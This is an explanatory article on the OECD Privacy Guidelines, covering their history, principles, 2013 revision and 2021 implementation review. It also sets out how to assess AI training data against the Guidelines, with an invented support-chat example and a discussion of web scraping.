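# The OECD Privacy Guidelines and their application to AI

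## What the Guidelines say and how they were written

The OECD Privacy Guidelines are a set of principles on how public bodies and companies should treat information about people. The governments of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted them on 23 September 1980 and revised them on 11 July 2013. They were the first internationally agreed privacy principles, and many legislatures have drawn on them since. The Guidelines cover personal data, which paragraph 1 defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable individual", whatever technology handles the data. They therefore apply to artificial intelligence (AI) systems that handle such data, although the text does not mention AI.

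The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation with 38 member countries. Its Council can adopt Decisions, which bind every member that does not abstain, and Recommendations, which are not legally binding. The Guidelines are the annex to the *Recommendation of the Council concerning Guidelines Governing the Protection of Privacy* (1980). According to the notes in its current edition, a Recommendation is a political commitment that Adherents, the countries that have accepted it, are expected to do their best to carry out. A company that breaches the Guidelines faces legal consequences only where a national law contains a similar rule. Countries outside the OECD may also adhere, but none had done so by March 2021, when the Secretary-General submitted the *Report on the Implementation of the Recommendation of the Council concerning Guidelines* (2021).

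The OECD's Digital Policy Committee is responsible for the Recommendation and works on it mostly through its Working Party on Data Governance and Privacy (the Working Party), a group of government delegates. The Working Party meets in Paris every spring and autumn, according to *The Agency's participation in international fora* (2024), by Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD. In 2019, the Working Party and a separate body for security replaced the Working Party on Security and Privacy in the Digital Economy. The new Working Party first met in November 2019. That month the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO (2019), announced that its deputy commissioner Steve Wood would chair the group, and listed practical guidance on the use of AI among the group's tasks.

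### How the 1980 text came about

Legislators took up privacy in the late 1960s, when governments began to keep records about citizens on mainframe computers. The German state of Hesse passed a data protection act in 1970, and Sweden passed the first national one in 1973. The United States followed with its Privacy Act in 1974, and France passed a law in 1978. *The Evolving Privacy Landscape* (2011), the OECD's own history, reports that more than a third of the organisation's 24 members had legislated by 1980. These laws rested on similar ideas. In 1973 a US government committee had set out "fair information practices", which banned secret record systems, gave people a way to see and correct their records, and required consent for any new use of a record. Several of the OECD's principles are recognisable in that list.

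The laws differed, however, and some restricted the export of data. Sweden, for example, required official permission to send personal data abroad. Apart from any concern about privacy, this was a problem for the OECD because it had a mandate to promote growth and trade. In 1974 it held a two-day seminar for almost 100 people, with sessions on personal identifiers, citizens' access to their files and rules for data that cross borders. A larger symposium followed in Vienna in September 1977, with about 300 participants from governments, business and international bodies. There Louis Joinet, the president of the French data protection authority, said, "Information is power, and economic information is economic power." He also warned that countries might lose some of their sovereignty to supranational data flows.

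Early in 1978 the OECD set up an expert group under Justice Michael Kirby of Australia and gave it until July 1979 to write guidelines that would bring national laws closer together. The group aimed to protect privacy and to keep personal data moving between countries. It hoped that protecting privacy would help data move, because countries that all accepted the same minimum protections would have little reason to stop data from leaving. The explanatory memorandum published with the 1980 text nonetheless acknowledges an "inherent conflict" between protecting personal data and letting it flow freely. Kirby later called it "something of a miracle" that the Guidelines emerged at all.

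The memorandum also records where the experts disagreed. Some European laws already listed types of data, such as race, religious beliefs and criminal records, whose collection called for special limits. The opposing view, reflected in US legislation, was that no data are sensitive in themselves because sensitivity depends on context and use. The group could not define a set of data that everyone regarded as sensitive, so the principle on collection calls for limits only in general terms. Some members wanted to protect data about companies as well as people, but too few agreed. The group decided against confining the Guidelines to computer processing, partly because automatic and manual handling were hard to separate and partly because record-keepers could have evaded the rules by going back to paper. It postponed deciding which country's law should govern data that pass through several countries.

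In the same month, the Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation, adopted a data protection treaty, Convention 108. The core principles of the two texts are very similar, and their drafters had kept in close touch. But the Convention binds the countries that ratify it, and it deals mainly with automatic processing.

### The eight basic principles

Part Two of the Guidelines contains eight basic principles, one per paragraph. Two terms recur in them. The data subject is the individual to whom personal data relate, and the data controller is the party that decides about the contents and use of the data, even if an agent collects or processes them.

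- Collection limitation (paragraph 7): there should be limits to the collection of personal data, and collectors should use lawful and fair means and, where appropriate, have the data subject's knowledge or consent.
- Data quality (paragraph 8): personal data should be relevant to their purpose and, as far as that purpose requires, accurate, complete and current.
- Purpose specification (paragraph 9): the data controller should state its purposes by the time it collects the data, and should later keep to those purposes or to compatible ones that it states at each change.
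- Use limitation (paragraph 10): the data controller should not disclose or use the data for anything else, unless the data subject consents or the law authorises it.
- Security safeguards (paragraph 11): reasonable safeguards should protect the data against risks such as loss, unauthorised access and disclosure.
- Openness (paragraph 12): people should be able to find out easily what kinds of personal data exist, what the main uses are, and who the data controller is and where it resides.
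- Individual participation (paragraph 13): individuals should be able to learn whether a data controller has data about them, to obtain those data in an intelligible form, and to challenge them and, if the challenge succeeds, have them erased or corrected.
- Accountability (paragraph 14): the data controller should answer for complying with the measures that put the other seven principles into effect.

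The principles overlap, and the experts wanted readers to treat them as a whole. They thought the right to see and challenge one's data was perhaps the most important safeguard, so they made paragraph 13, which sets out that right, much more specific than the paragraphs around it. Paragraph 13 requires a data controller to give reasons for refusing a request for access, but not for other decisions based on personal data, such as turning down a loan. The experts had some sympathy for a general right to reasons for adverse decisions, but judged it too broad for a privacy text.

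### Scope, exceptions and minimum standards

Paragraph 2 applies the Guidelines to both the public and private sectors, but only to personal data that pose a risk to privacy and individual liberties. The risk may come from how the data are processed, their nature, or the context in which they are used. Facts that look harmless can therefore fall within the scope in a context where they harm the person concerned. The 1980 memorandum excludes anonymous statistics and private notebooks from the scope.

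Paragraph 3 allows countries to protect some categories of data more strictly than others, and warns against any reading that would unduly limit freedom of expression. Paragraph 4 allows governments to make exceptions, for instance for national security or public policy, but these must be as few as possible and known to the public. The experts thought it enough for people to know in general that certain files exist, without knowing every detail. Paragraph 5 acknowledges that in a federation the division of powers may affect how far the national government can apply the Guidelines.

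Paragraph 6 makes the Guidelines a minimum standard, so a country can protect personal data more strictly and still observe them. Complying with the Guidelines is therefore weak evidence that a company has complied with any particular country's law, which may require much more.

### What the 2013 revision changed

Preparations for a revision began in 2010. The OECD again convened an expert group, chaired by Jennifer Stoddart, then Privacy Commissioner of Canada. This time its members came from regulators, business, universities and civil society as well as governments. The group concluded that the balance in the eight principles remained generally sound. The only notable change to their wording was in paragraph 13, where "him" became "them".

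The additions concern how to put the principles into practice, and the OECD explained them in a supplementary memorandum to its *Recommendation of the Council concerning Guidelines governing the Protection of Privacy* (2013). The largest is Part Three, a single long paragraph on accountability. Under this paragraph, numbered 15, a data controller should run a privacy management programme made up of internal policies, safeguards based on risk assessment, oversight arrangements and plans for dealing with inquiries and incidents. The programme should suit the scale and sensitivity of the operation, so a small firm with very sensitive records may need a demanding one. The controller should also be ready to demonstrate the programme to a regulator, even when nobody has alleged a breach.

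The same paragraph introduced breach notification. A data controller should notify the authorities of a significant security breach that affects personal data, and should also notify the data subjects if the breach is likely to adversely affect them. The experts did not want a notice for every minor incident, because people who receive too many notices stop reading them.

The 1980 Recommendation asked member countries to take the principles "into account" in their legislation, while the 2013 version asks them to implement the Guidelines. Paragraph 19 now calls for national privacy strategies that co-ordinate the work of different ministries, laws protecting privacy, and privacy enforcement authorities. These authorities are public bodies, such as privacy commissioners, that can investigate or bring proceedings. They should decide impartially and have the resources and technical expertise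 to do their work. The 1980 text did not explicitly call for such authorities and left countries free to rely on the courts or existing agencies.

The revision also rewrote the rules on transborder flows, the movement of personal data across national borders.

| | 1980 text | 2013 text |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of the data controller | None in this part, which addresses governments only | The data controller remains accountable for data under its control, wherever they are (paragraph 16) |
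| Countries concerned | Flows between OECD members (paragraph 17) | Flows between a member and any other country (paragraph 17) |
| Test for restrictions | A member should not restrict flows, except where the other member does not yet substantially observe the Guidelines, where re-export would get round domestic privacy law, or where specially regulated data would lack equivalent protection | A member should not restrict flows where the other country substantially observes the Guidelines, or where sufficient safeguards exist, including effective enforcement |
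| Limit on restrictions | No obstacles beyond what privacy protection requires (paragraph 18) | Restrictions in proportion to the risk, given the sensitivity of the data and the purpose and context of processing (paragraph 18) |

Under the 1980 Guidelines, whether personal data could move freely to another country depended on that country's law. Since the 2013 revision, the data controller's conduct has counted too. For example, a government should let a company send customer records to a processor in a country with weak privacy law if contracts, audits and similar measures keep the data protected and someone can enforce those measures when they fail. The company remains accountable in any case. The revision also added to paragraph 6 that a country's stricter measures "may impact transborder flows", so members can still go beyond the minimum even if that restricts the movement of data.

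### Influence on later rules

A committee of the Canadian Standards Association used the Guidelines as the starting point for a model privacy code. It moved accountability to the front and made consent a separate principle. The Guidelines mention consent only in the paragraphs on collection and use. Canada's Parliament then wrote the code into the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, the federal privacy law for the private sector, which came into force in January 2001.

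Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies around the Pacific, modelled its 2005 Privacy Framework on the 1980 Guidelines and drew on the 2013 revision when it updated the framework, as APEC (2015) acknowledges in the preamble. Unlike the Guidelines, the APEC framework has a category of "publicly available information", which includes whatever individuals knowingly make public about themselves. The framework applies to such information only in a limited way, and a company may not need to give notice that it is collecting it. The Guidelines treat personal data on an open web page like any other personal data.

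The Guidelines' record on their second aim is more mixed. The OECD judged in 2011 that they had shaped legislation successfully but had done less to balance protecting data with avoiding barriers to its movement. New Zealand, Australia and Canada had written laws that allowed data to flow abroad by default, while Japan and Korea prohibited transfers abroad without consent.

### How a language model is trained

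A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its predictions depend on a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, and training is the process of setting them.

The first stage is pre-training. The developer assembles an enormous body of text, called the training data. Much of it usually comes from scraping, the automated collection of data from websites, and some comes from publishers and other owners who license their archives. Software filters the text, removes duplicates and splits it into short units called tokens. For each position in a passage, the model then computes the probability of every possible next token. An algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that follows and adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more probable. After a vast number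 of these steps, the parameters reflect grammar, style and many facts, including facts about people named in the text. The parameters are not a searchable copy of the training data, although a model can sometimes reproduce passages word for word. If the developer later deletes a document from its files, the finished model's parameters do not change.

A pre-trained model continues whatever text it receives, so developers fine-tune it to make it a useful assistant, which means training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material. This material may consist of sample questions with good answers, or of reviewers' ratings comparing several answers to the same question. Some developers also use conversations that people have had with their products. Personal data can therefore come from chatbot users and from people who have never used a chatbot but appear on scraped web pages.

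## How the OECD checks that countries follow the Guidelines

The OECD asks governments what they have done to follow the Guidelines, but it cannot penalise a country that ignores them. The 2013 Recommendation instructs the responsible committee to monitor how countries carry it out and to report to the Council within five years, and after that "as appropriate". The first such review began in 2018 and ended with a report the Secretary-General submitted in March 2021.

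### The review of 2018 to 2021

The five years ended in July 2018, and the Working Party's predecessor agreed on a method that November. It wanted to learn what governments were doing to implement the Guidelines, so that it could identify good practices and offer them practical tools. It did not aim to grade countries, and the final report does not rank them.

In April 2019 the OECD's staff sent an online questionnaire to all Adherents and to the non-members that take part in the committee's work. Thirty-one countries answered, including 28 Adherents and three others, Brazil, Singapore and Thailand. Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden were among the OECD members that did not answer.

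The OECD also held roundtables in 2019 on accountability and on enforcement in the face of new technologies. Online meetings in 2020 covered government access to company data, laws that keep data inside a country, and regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tries out a new use of data under a regulator's guidance. A group of over 60 experts from government, business, civil society and universities helped choose the topics and the survey questions. Jennifer Stoddart, who had led the experts behind the 2013 revision, co-chaired the group with Gwendal Le Grand of the French data protection authority.

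The Working Party discussed a first draft at its opening meeting in November 2019, a second in April 2020 and a third in November 2020. The committee approved the final version on 12 March 2021.

### What governments answered

The table gives some of the results that the OECD reported.

| Subject | Answers from the 31 countries |
|---|---|
| The Guidelines are a useful standard or reference point for national policy | 21 yes, 4 no, 6 did not know |
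| The definitions need changes or additions | 9 yes, 6 no, 16 did not know |
| The country belongs to a multilateral agreement or legal framework on data flows | Over 84% |
| National law restricts transfers of personal data abroad | Over 80% |
| The country has a national privacy strategy | 7 |
| The country measures whether its privacy measures for businesses work | 4 |
| Catching up with technology is a challenge for regulation | 27 |

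Many of the countries that found the Guidelines useful said they had modelled their laws on them. Others saw them as a possible bridge between countries with laws like the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, and countries without such laws. Iceland, Lithuania, Norway and Switzerland said their reference points are now the GDPR and Convention 108+, the modernised version of the Council of Europe's treaty. The Guidelines set a minimum standard, so they add little for countries that already apply stricter binding rules.

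The 84% figure has limitations. Nineteen countries named Convention 108, 18 the GDPR, 17 the Privacy Shield and seven the APEC framework. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the Privacy Shield, an arrangement for sending personal data from the EU to the United States, in July 2020, after the survey but before the report. Belonging to an agreement also doesn't mean that data move freely. About 36% of the countries had data localisation rules, which require companies to store or process data within the country.

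All these answers are governments' descriptions of their own conduct, and the method included no independent check. They are most reliable on matters of public record, such as the fact that every country that answered had a privacy law and every Adherent among them had a privacy enforcement authority. They are much less useful for judging whether the laws work. Respondents named a lack of resources as the most common obstacle to enforcement, but the OECD acknowledged having no robust information on how the authorities were governed and funded.

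### Why the OECD left the text alone

Just under half of the countries wanted no further guidance on the eight basic principles. Almost all of the rest named use limitation, and the next most common choices were security safeguards, purpose specification and collection limitation. The report's conclusions, however, say that almost all responding countries wanted guidance on how these principles apply to new technologies and accountability. The survey count does not support this, although the conclusions may also reflect later discussions.

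Very few countries proposed changing the principles, and a few firmly opposed it. The experts also considered the principles sound. Governments valued the technology-neutral wording because it can stay the same as technology changes. They also worried that changes would move the Guidelines away from other privacy texts. The definition of personal data, for instance, covers more and more data as better analysis makes it easier to identify people from data that once looked anonymous. But the GDPR, Convention 108 and the APEC framework define the term in much the same way, and a new OECD definition could have made these systems harder to reconcile.

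The OECD therefore proposed guidance on implementation and possibly amendments to the 2013 supplementary memorandum. Guidance can add detail without governments having to renegotiate the Guidelines, but it carries less weight because governments have committed to the Guidelines, not to later advice on how to interpret them.

One suggestion concerned how long a data controller may keep personal data, which none of the eight principles expressly limits. One country argued that a limit follows from the purpose specification principle, because a controller that has fulfilled all its purposes has no remaining basis for storing the data. The 2013 reviewers had debated the same point and observed that many privacy laws contain a retention rule, but that the periods vary widely, depending for example on whether the data are used for research or medical care. They left these "lower level machinery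 questions" to national law, but warned that keeping data indefinitely can harm reputations, lead to unforeseen uses and make breaches more damaging.

The 2021 report left the matter open, listing retention limits only among the safeguards that countries might discuss further. The argument from purpose specification is sound, but it helps only if the controller states its purposes narrowly, because a company that collects data "to improve its services" can always claim that the purpose continues.

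### AI and consent

Over 80% of the countries in the survey chose AI and big data analytics as the technologies that made personal data hardest to protect. All but two were concerned about ethical issues, including bias and discrimination. At the November 2019 roundtable, experts said that developers need large datasets to build accurate AI systems and that these datasets increase privacy risks. They added that most AI guidelines mention privacy only in general terms, without connecting particular risks to what AI systems can do. Some experts also noted that the basic principles concern effects on individuals, while mass processing can affect society as a whole.

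The OECD notes that people have difficulty consenting to uses of their data that they cannot foresee. AI developers may use personal data in ways nobody anticipated when it was collected, and the processing is often hard to understand. Longer privacy notices do not necessarily help. People face legalistic explanations and constant requests to click "accept", and they often have to accept the terms or go without the service. The OECD concluded that privacy regimes need protections in addition to notice and consent, and should pay more attention to how organisations use data.

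It nonetheless considered the existing principles adequate on this point. Paragraph 7 calls for the data subject's knowledge or consent only "where appropriate", and the 1980 memorandum treats knowledge as the minimum. The drafters had therefore already accepted that consent is sometimes impractical. However, developers cannot tell from "where appropriate" when they may do without consent. The responding countries asked for guidance on this, including examples that involve AI.

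The discussion also focuses on people who use a digital service. Someone whose details a developer scrapes from a web page has no terms to accept or refuse, and may never learn that the developer collected them. Governments also answered the survey more than three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so their answers on AI can hardly account for today's chatbots.

### Three gaps

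The OECD identified three areas in which countries needed more help: accountability, barriers to data flows and individuals' rights.

Participants in the roundtables doubted that people in different legal systems and languages meant the same thing by "accountability". They also did not agree on how a company should define and assess privacy risks, and questioned whether small firms could run a privacy management programme. Some wanted accountability to extend beyond obeying the law, so that organisations would act as "responsible and ethical stewards" of personal data. Seventeen countries saw room to expand the memorandum on this subject. One wanted the Guidelines to specify whom a data controller is accountable to, such as regulators, data subjects or shareholders.

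The gap concerning data flows had two parts: data localisation had become more common since 2013, and governments disagreed about when it is justified. A consultant's study for the review recommended judging localisation laws by the proportionality test in paragraph 18. A government would ask whether a law achieves its aim, whether a less restrictive measure would do, and what would happen if other countries copied it. The study also found too little evidence on the economic effects of localisation.

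The other part was government access to data that companies hold. Japan raised it at the Working Party's meeting in November 2019, arguing that companies hesitate to send personal data to a country where the authorities have unlimited access. The OECD first tried to measure the problem by having a consultant examine the transparency reports of 20 internet companies, which give figures on governments' requests for data. The reports differed too much, and relied too heavily on the companies' unverified accounts, to show how often governments obtain data. In a further survey in July 2020, 17 countries described their safeguards, and their answers had much in common. But many delegates felt that the Working Party lacked experts in national security and policing, so its parent committee took over the subject in late 2020.

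The GDPR gives individuals several rights that the Guidelines contain only in part or not at all. One is data portability, the right to receive one's data in a common machine-readable format or have them sent to another company. Paragraph 13 arguably covers receiving the data, because it requires them to be in an intelligible form, but it does not cover the transfer to another company. The OECD also mentioned erasure and the right to object to automated decisions. It had not yet decided what changes or guidance these rights required.

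### What followed

The most visible result was the OECD's *Declaration on Government Access to Personal Data Held by Private Sector Entities* (2022). Ministers and other representatives of the 38 OECD members and the EU adopted it in Gran Canaria, Spain, on 14 December 2022, after experts from 33 members and the EU had met 18 times to prepare it. It was the first intergovernmental agreement on common safeguards for privacy when governments obtain personal data for law enforcement and national security. The exceptions in paragraph 4 of the Guidelines had left such access largely unaddressed.

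The declaration sets out seven principles:

- Legal basis: a binding legal framework governs access and sets limits on it.
- Legitimate aims: governments seek data only for specified aims, without excess, and never to suppress criticism or dissent.
- Approvals: the law lays down rules for prior approval, which are stricter where access intrudes more seriously on privacy.
- Data handling: only authorised staff handle the data, and they keep them no longer than the law allows.
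- Transparency: the rules are public, and companies may publish aggregate figures on the requests they receive.
- Oversight: impartial bodies can investigate and deal with violations.
- Redress: individuals have effective remedies, although secrecy may prevent them from learning whether an authority accessed their data.

According to the OECD, the principles reflect its members' existing laws and practices, and each country interprets them within its own legal framework. The declaration therefore gives governments little reason to change what they do. Its practical use is in data transfers, because governments whose laws require safeguards for data sent abroad agree to count a destination country's effective implementation of the principles in that country's favour. The declaration doesn't cover cases where authorities buy personal data commercially, gather publicly available data, or receive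 data that companies hand over voluntarily, though it acknowledges calls for further work on them.

In 2023, the Working Party produced implementation guidance on accountability. The notes to the current edition of the Recommendation mention no similar guidance on data localisation or individuals' rights. The OECD's *AI data governance and privacy* later compared the Guidelines with the organisation's AI Principles, which date from 2019. It found that AI policy specialists and privacy specialists often work separately, which can lead to misunderstandings and complicate compliance.

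The OECD also reviewed its 2007 *Recommendation of the Council on Cross-border Co-operation*, which asks countries to let their privacy enforcement authorities help one another enforce privacy laws, for example by sharing information or obtaining documents for a foreign investigation. An authority may decline a request but should give its reasons. In the 2019 survey, 23 countries reported that their authority had sought help from another country or referred a complaint to one, and only four reported that theirs had ever refused a request. Almost three quarters considered incompatible laws a main obstacle to co-operation.

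The review dates from 2023, according to *The OECD Council recommendation on cross-border co-operation*, a summary on the digital policy website Digital Watch. The review found that authorities had gained powers but still had trouble enforcing the law beyond their borders and working with regulators in other fields. The OECD considered the principles of the 2007 text solid and left open whether to add guidance or revise the text itself.

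According to the OECD, the next report to the Council on the Guidelines was due in 2026. No public version had been found by early December 2026, but the Council may already have received the report. The OECD (2023) published the previous one in its series of digital economy papers in November 2023, more than two and a half years after the Secretary-General had submitted it.

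## How to test AI training data against the Guidelines

A developer or regulator can test AI training data against the Guidelines in three steps, although the Guidelines contain no special procedure for AI. The first step is to check how the developer obtained the personal data (collection, paragraph 7). The second is to check whether training fits the purposes for which someone collected the data (purpose and use, paragraphs 9 and 10). The third is to check whether the developer can follow the principles in practice and demonstrate that it does (accountability, paragraphs 14 and 15). A developer that fails one step cannot make up for it by passing the others.

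The OECD did much of the preliminary work for such tests in its 2024 report on AI and privacy. Its staff drafted the report for the Working Party and a separate working party on AI governance, with advice from a new expert group on AI, data and privacy. Officials from Israel and Singapore co-chaired the group with a representative of IEEE, an engineering association. According to the report, personal data that anyone can read online are not automatically free to collect for training.

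The report also compares the Guidelines with the five OECD AI Principles that apply to everyone who develops or uses AI. It finds a large overlap on human rights, transparency, security and accountability, and a small one on economic growth and the environment. Specialists in the two fields use some of the same words differently. In AI policy, "fairness" usually means that a system's results are not biased against groups such as women or ethnic minorities, while in privacy policy it means handling data openly and as people would reasonably expect. Paragraph 7 uses "fair" in the privacy sense, so a dataset can be balanced across groups and still have been collected unfairly.

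### Step one: collection

Training data usually come from several sources, which raise different questions. The taxonomy in the OECD's 2025 policy paper, *Mapping relevant data collection mechanisms for AI training*, separates data that developers collect directly from data that they obtain through third parties (OECD summary, reproduced in Price 2025, *Policy Paper*). The first two rows of the table cover data collected directly, and the other three cover data from third parties.

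| Source | Examples | Main question under paragraph 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Provided and observed data | Messages to a chatbot or helpdesk, activity on a social network | Did users know that the company would train AI on their data? |
| Voluntary donations | Records that a person or organisation contributes | Did the donor understand the use, and do the records describe other people? |
| Commercial licensing | Datasets from data brokers and marketplaces | Did the seller obtain the data lawfully and fairly? |
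| Open data | Public or private datasets under an open licence | Did the publisher check for personal data, or only for copyright? |
| Scraping | Automated copies of web pages | What did the developer leave out, and how could people learn of the collection? |

The OECD intended the taxonomy as a basis for later work on privacy, so its categories do not rank the sources. The questions in the last column apply paragraph 7 to each source. A dataset can belong in more than one row. Common Crawl, for example, is a freely available collection of scraped web pages, so a developer that downloads it is using scraped data even if it never runs a scraper.

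For each source, the developer should ask whether the data was collected within limits, lawfully, fairly and, where appropriate, with the knowledge or consent of the people it describes. Whether collection was lawful depends on national law. As examples of unfair collection, the drafters of the 1980 text had in mind hidden recording devices and people being tricked into giving information, according to the explanatory memorandum that the OECD (2013) reprinted with the revised Guidelines.

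According to the same memorandum, the drafters wanted lawmakers to use "limits" to end "the indiscriminate collection of personal data", but did not prescribe how. They listed several kinds of limit, concerning for example data quality, specially sensitive data or the type of data controller. One was that collection should "possibly" stop at the minimum necessary for the specified purpose. Many later laws, including the GDPR and the California Privacy Rights Act, contain a firm rule, known as data minimisation, that an organisation may process only the personal data it needs for its purpose. The OECD calls this rule implicit in the Guidelines. That is a slightly generous reading of "possibly", although paragraph 8 supports it by requiring data to be relevant to their purpose.

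Data minimisation requires developers to consider whether less personal data would be enough for training, but it does not ban personal data or cap their volume. The OECD acknowledges that developers often cannot tell in advance which personal data a model will need. They can still experiment, for instance by training small models with and without a certain type of record and comparing the results. The OECD also suggests choosing better data over more data, and describes techniques that may help, such as synthetic data, which are artificial records with the same statistical patterns as real ones. Synthetic data are only a partial solution, because real records sometimes reappear among them and some research has found that models deteriorate when they train on too much synthetic data.

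The drafters treated the data subject's knowledge as the minimum, but the words "where appropriate" allow exceptions even to that. The drafters' examples were criminal investigations, where telling a suspect could defeat the purpose, and routine updates to mailing lists, which affect people very little. Scraping for AI resembles neither case, because public notice would not prevent a developer from training a model, and the model may repeat what it learned about someone to millions of users. A developer can reasonably argue that it cannot contact everyone whose name appears on the web. That is a good reason not to seek individual consent, but a weaker reason not to publish which kinds of sites it scrapes and how people can object.

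### Step two: purpose and use

Under paragraph 9, a new purpose must be "not incompatible" with the original ones. This wording makes the test fairly lenient, since a new purpose can differ from the old one without conflicting with it. The 1980 memorandum contains no list of criteria, only a warning against introducing new purposes arbitrarily. In practice, one can ask how far the new use departs from what people expected and whether it could harm them. If the purposes are incompatible, the data controller needs consent or legal authority under paragraph 10, such as a law that opens administrative records to researchers.

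When a company trains a model on its own customers' data, the original purpose is whatever it told the customers. Scraped data is less straightforward. In its 2024 report, the OECD says that people who shared their data for one use have not necessarily agreed to AI training, and that later uses must be compatible with the original purpose. A developer could argue that it is a new data controller and that training was its purpose from the start, so there is no change of purpose to test. The OECD's stricter view is more convincing, because otherwise any company could escape the limits set by a dataset's original purpose by copying the data.

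The test is even harder to apply to a general-purpose model. One language model can summarise contracts, write advertisements and answer medical questions, and its developer cannot foresee every use. A stated purpose of "training a language model" describes a product rather than a use, so hardly any later use would be incompatible with it.

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, has addressed this problem in its guidance on the GDPR, which has a similar rule on purposes. The CNIL distinguishes between AI systems whose later use the developer knows during development and those whose later use is still unknown. If the use is known, and its purpose is specific, explicit and legitimate, the CNIL accepts that the purpose of development is too. One of its examples is an organisation that collects photos of trains with passengers on board to train a system that measures how busy trains are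 at stations. But development and use remain separate operations, and the organisation must check the legal basis, notice, minimisation and retention periods for each.

For general-purpose AI, CNIL's *AI checklist* (2026) asks developers to state the type of system, such as a large language model, and its technically feasible functions and capabilities. A law firm's article on Mondaq, which appears to describe an earlier draft, lists further details, including the riskiest foreseeable capabilities and the functions the developer has excluded by design.

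During a public consultation, some respondents objected to dividing an AI project into development and deployment, since many companies adapt an existing model directly to a particular task. In its *Summary of contributions* (2024), the regulator CNIL conceded that such projects complicate the division. It kept the division because some suppliers build a model from scratch, and that stage involves the most data.

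The CNIL's approach gives the developer of a general-purpose model something definite to write down, but it does little to restrict how the model is used later, because a language model can do many things and CNIL's *AI system development* limits these recommendations to the development phase. Under the Guidelines, the data controller should therefore repeat the compatibility test once someone chooses a specific use for the model that involves personal data.

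### Step three: accountability

Paragraphs 14 and 15 make the data controller accountable and call for a privacy management programme that suits its operations. The OECD (2023) added detail on the parts of such a programme in the guidance that followed its review of the Guidelines:

- Coverage: the programme applies to all personal data under the controller's control, including data that contractors process. Contracts should deal with matters such as the purpose of the processing, record-keeping, breaches, subcontractors and audits.
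- Safeguards: the controller identifies possible harms to people, from financial loss to discrimination and psychological manipulation, and chooses safeguards to match.
- Governance: top management provides money and staff, and a privacy officer reports to it directly.
- Response plans: named people handle inquiries, complaints and security breaches within a set procedure.
- Review: internal or external auditors check whether the programme works, and the controller updates it when the law, the technology or its contractors change.

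The guidance also warns that a company and its data subjects may have different interests. A breach may cost the company a fine but cause lasting harm to the people affected, so the company has an incentive to underestimate the risk. The company cannot transfer its responsibility to an insurer or a contractor, and it must comply with the basic principles even if a risk assessment finds no risk.

The 2023 guidance is not specific to AI. In its 2024 report, the OECD recommends building the stages of an AI system's life into privacy management programmes, because privacy risks differ from stage to stage. The report names the stages but does not assign tasks to them. The table shows one way to assign them.

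| Stage | Tasks for the privacy management programme |
|---|---|
| Plan and design | Specify the purpose, assess the risks, and have management decide whether to proceed |
| Collect and process data | Record every source, remove personal data that the model does not need, and sign contracts with suppliers |
| Build or adapt the model | Restrict access to the training data and record which dataset went into which version |
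| Test and validate | Check whether the model reveals personal data or invents facts about people |
| Make available | Publish a clear notice and a contact for inquiries |
| Operate and monitor | Answer requests, report significant breaches, and reassess the risks when the use changes |
| Retire | Delete or anonymise data that no longer serve a purpose |

The stages can overlap or repeat. For example, a company that fine-tunes its model on new conversations every month returns to the collection stage each time and should check the new data as it did the old.

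### An invented example: training on support chats

Suppose a broadband provider has 2 million customer support chats and wants to train a model on them to draft replies for support staff. About 4% of the chats, or 80,000, mention health, for instance when a customer needs the connection for a medical alarm. A notice at the start of each chat said that the firm keeps chats to solve the customer's problem and check service quality, but it did not mention AI.

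At the collection step, the chats count as provided data. The firm obtained them openly, so the main issue is how many of them it needs. A model can learn to answer questions about routers and bills without names, addresses or account numbers, so the firm should remove them. It should also leave out the chats that mention health, unless tests show that the model handles urgent cases badly without them. A filter that finds 95% of these health chats would still miss 4,000. Some of the chats may describe relatives who never saw the notice. National law may protect health data more strictly, as paragraph 3 allows.

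At the purpose step, drafting replies for the same support desk is probably not incompatible with the notice, because it is close to what the notice said. The firm must still specify the new purpose before it starts training. But customers would hardly expect the firm to identify those who are ill and advertise to them, or to give the chats to an AI company for a general-purpose model, so it would need their consent or legal authority for either use.

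At the accountability step, the OECD's guidance treats the use of sensitive data and large-scale AI processing that could significantly affect people as signs of high risk. The firm should therefore assess the risks before training. One risk is that the model repeats a customer's details in a reply to someone else. Staff can test for this by giving the model the opening words of real chats and checking whether it completes them. Deleting a chat after training will not remove its influence from the model, so the firm should decide in advance how to handle successful erasure requests. It could block the details in the model's output immediately and exclude the chat from the next training run.

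If the firm takes these measures, it has a good case under the Guidelines for training the support model. That case depends as much on the model's narrow purpose as on the filtering, so it would not apply to a general-purpose model trained on the same chats.

### The dispute over scraping

Scraped data is the hardest to reconcile with the principles because the developer has no relationship with most of the people whose data it collects. Scraping is also very common. *From scraping to ethical sharing*, a summary on the OECD's AI website, notes that widely used datasets such as Common Crawl and LAION-5B rely on large-scale scraping, often without explicit consent.

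The Global Privacy Assembly, a worldwide network of privacy enforcement authorities, issued a resolution on generative AI in October 2023. According to the OECD, the Assembly found it difficult to reconcile the massive and indiscriminate collection of training data with data minimisation and purpose limitation. Two months earlier, twelve authorities from its working group on enforcement had said in a joint statement that social media companies and other websites should protect the personal data on their pages from unlawful scraping, so scrapers are not solely responsible. In October 2024, members of the working group added that companies must follow privacy law when they use personal data to develop large language models, including data from their own platforms.

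Supporters of broad collection point out that models need large and varied training data to work well, and the OECD notes that data from many countries can help contain bias. A developer that scraped only a few well-documented sites might protect privacy better but produce a model that works badly for speakers of smaller languages. This is a good reason to collect varied data, but it does not show that a developer needs every page it can reach or the names and contact details on those pages.

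In Europe, the debate centres on "legitimate interests", one of the GDPR's legal grounds for processing personal data without consent. To rely on it, a developer must have a legitimate aim, need the data for that aim, and not interfere disproportionately with people's interests and rights. According to the OECD, this ground is in practice considered the most suitable for generative AI. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL, 2024), a think tank partly funded by companies, told the CNIL that it was more appropriate than consent for developing AI systems. CIPL argued that relying on legitimate interests requires the developer to assess the risks and adopt measures to reduce them.

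Legitimate interests can make collection lawful, but paragraph 7 also requires it to be limited and fair. The developer is the first to assess its own interests, and people who do not know about the scraping cannot challenge the result. The assessment is therefore a much stronger safeguard if the developer publishes its reasoning and sources and a regulator checks them.

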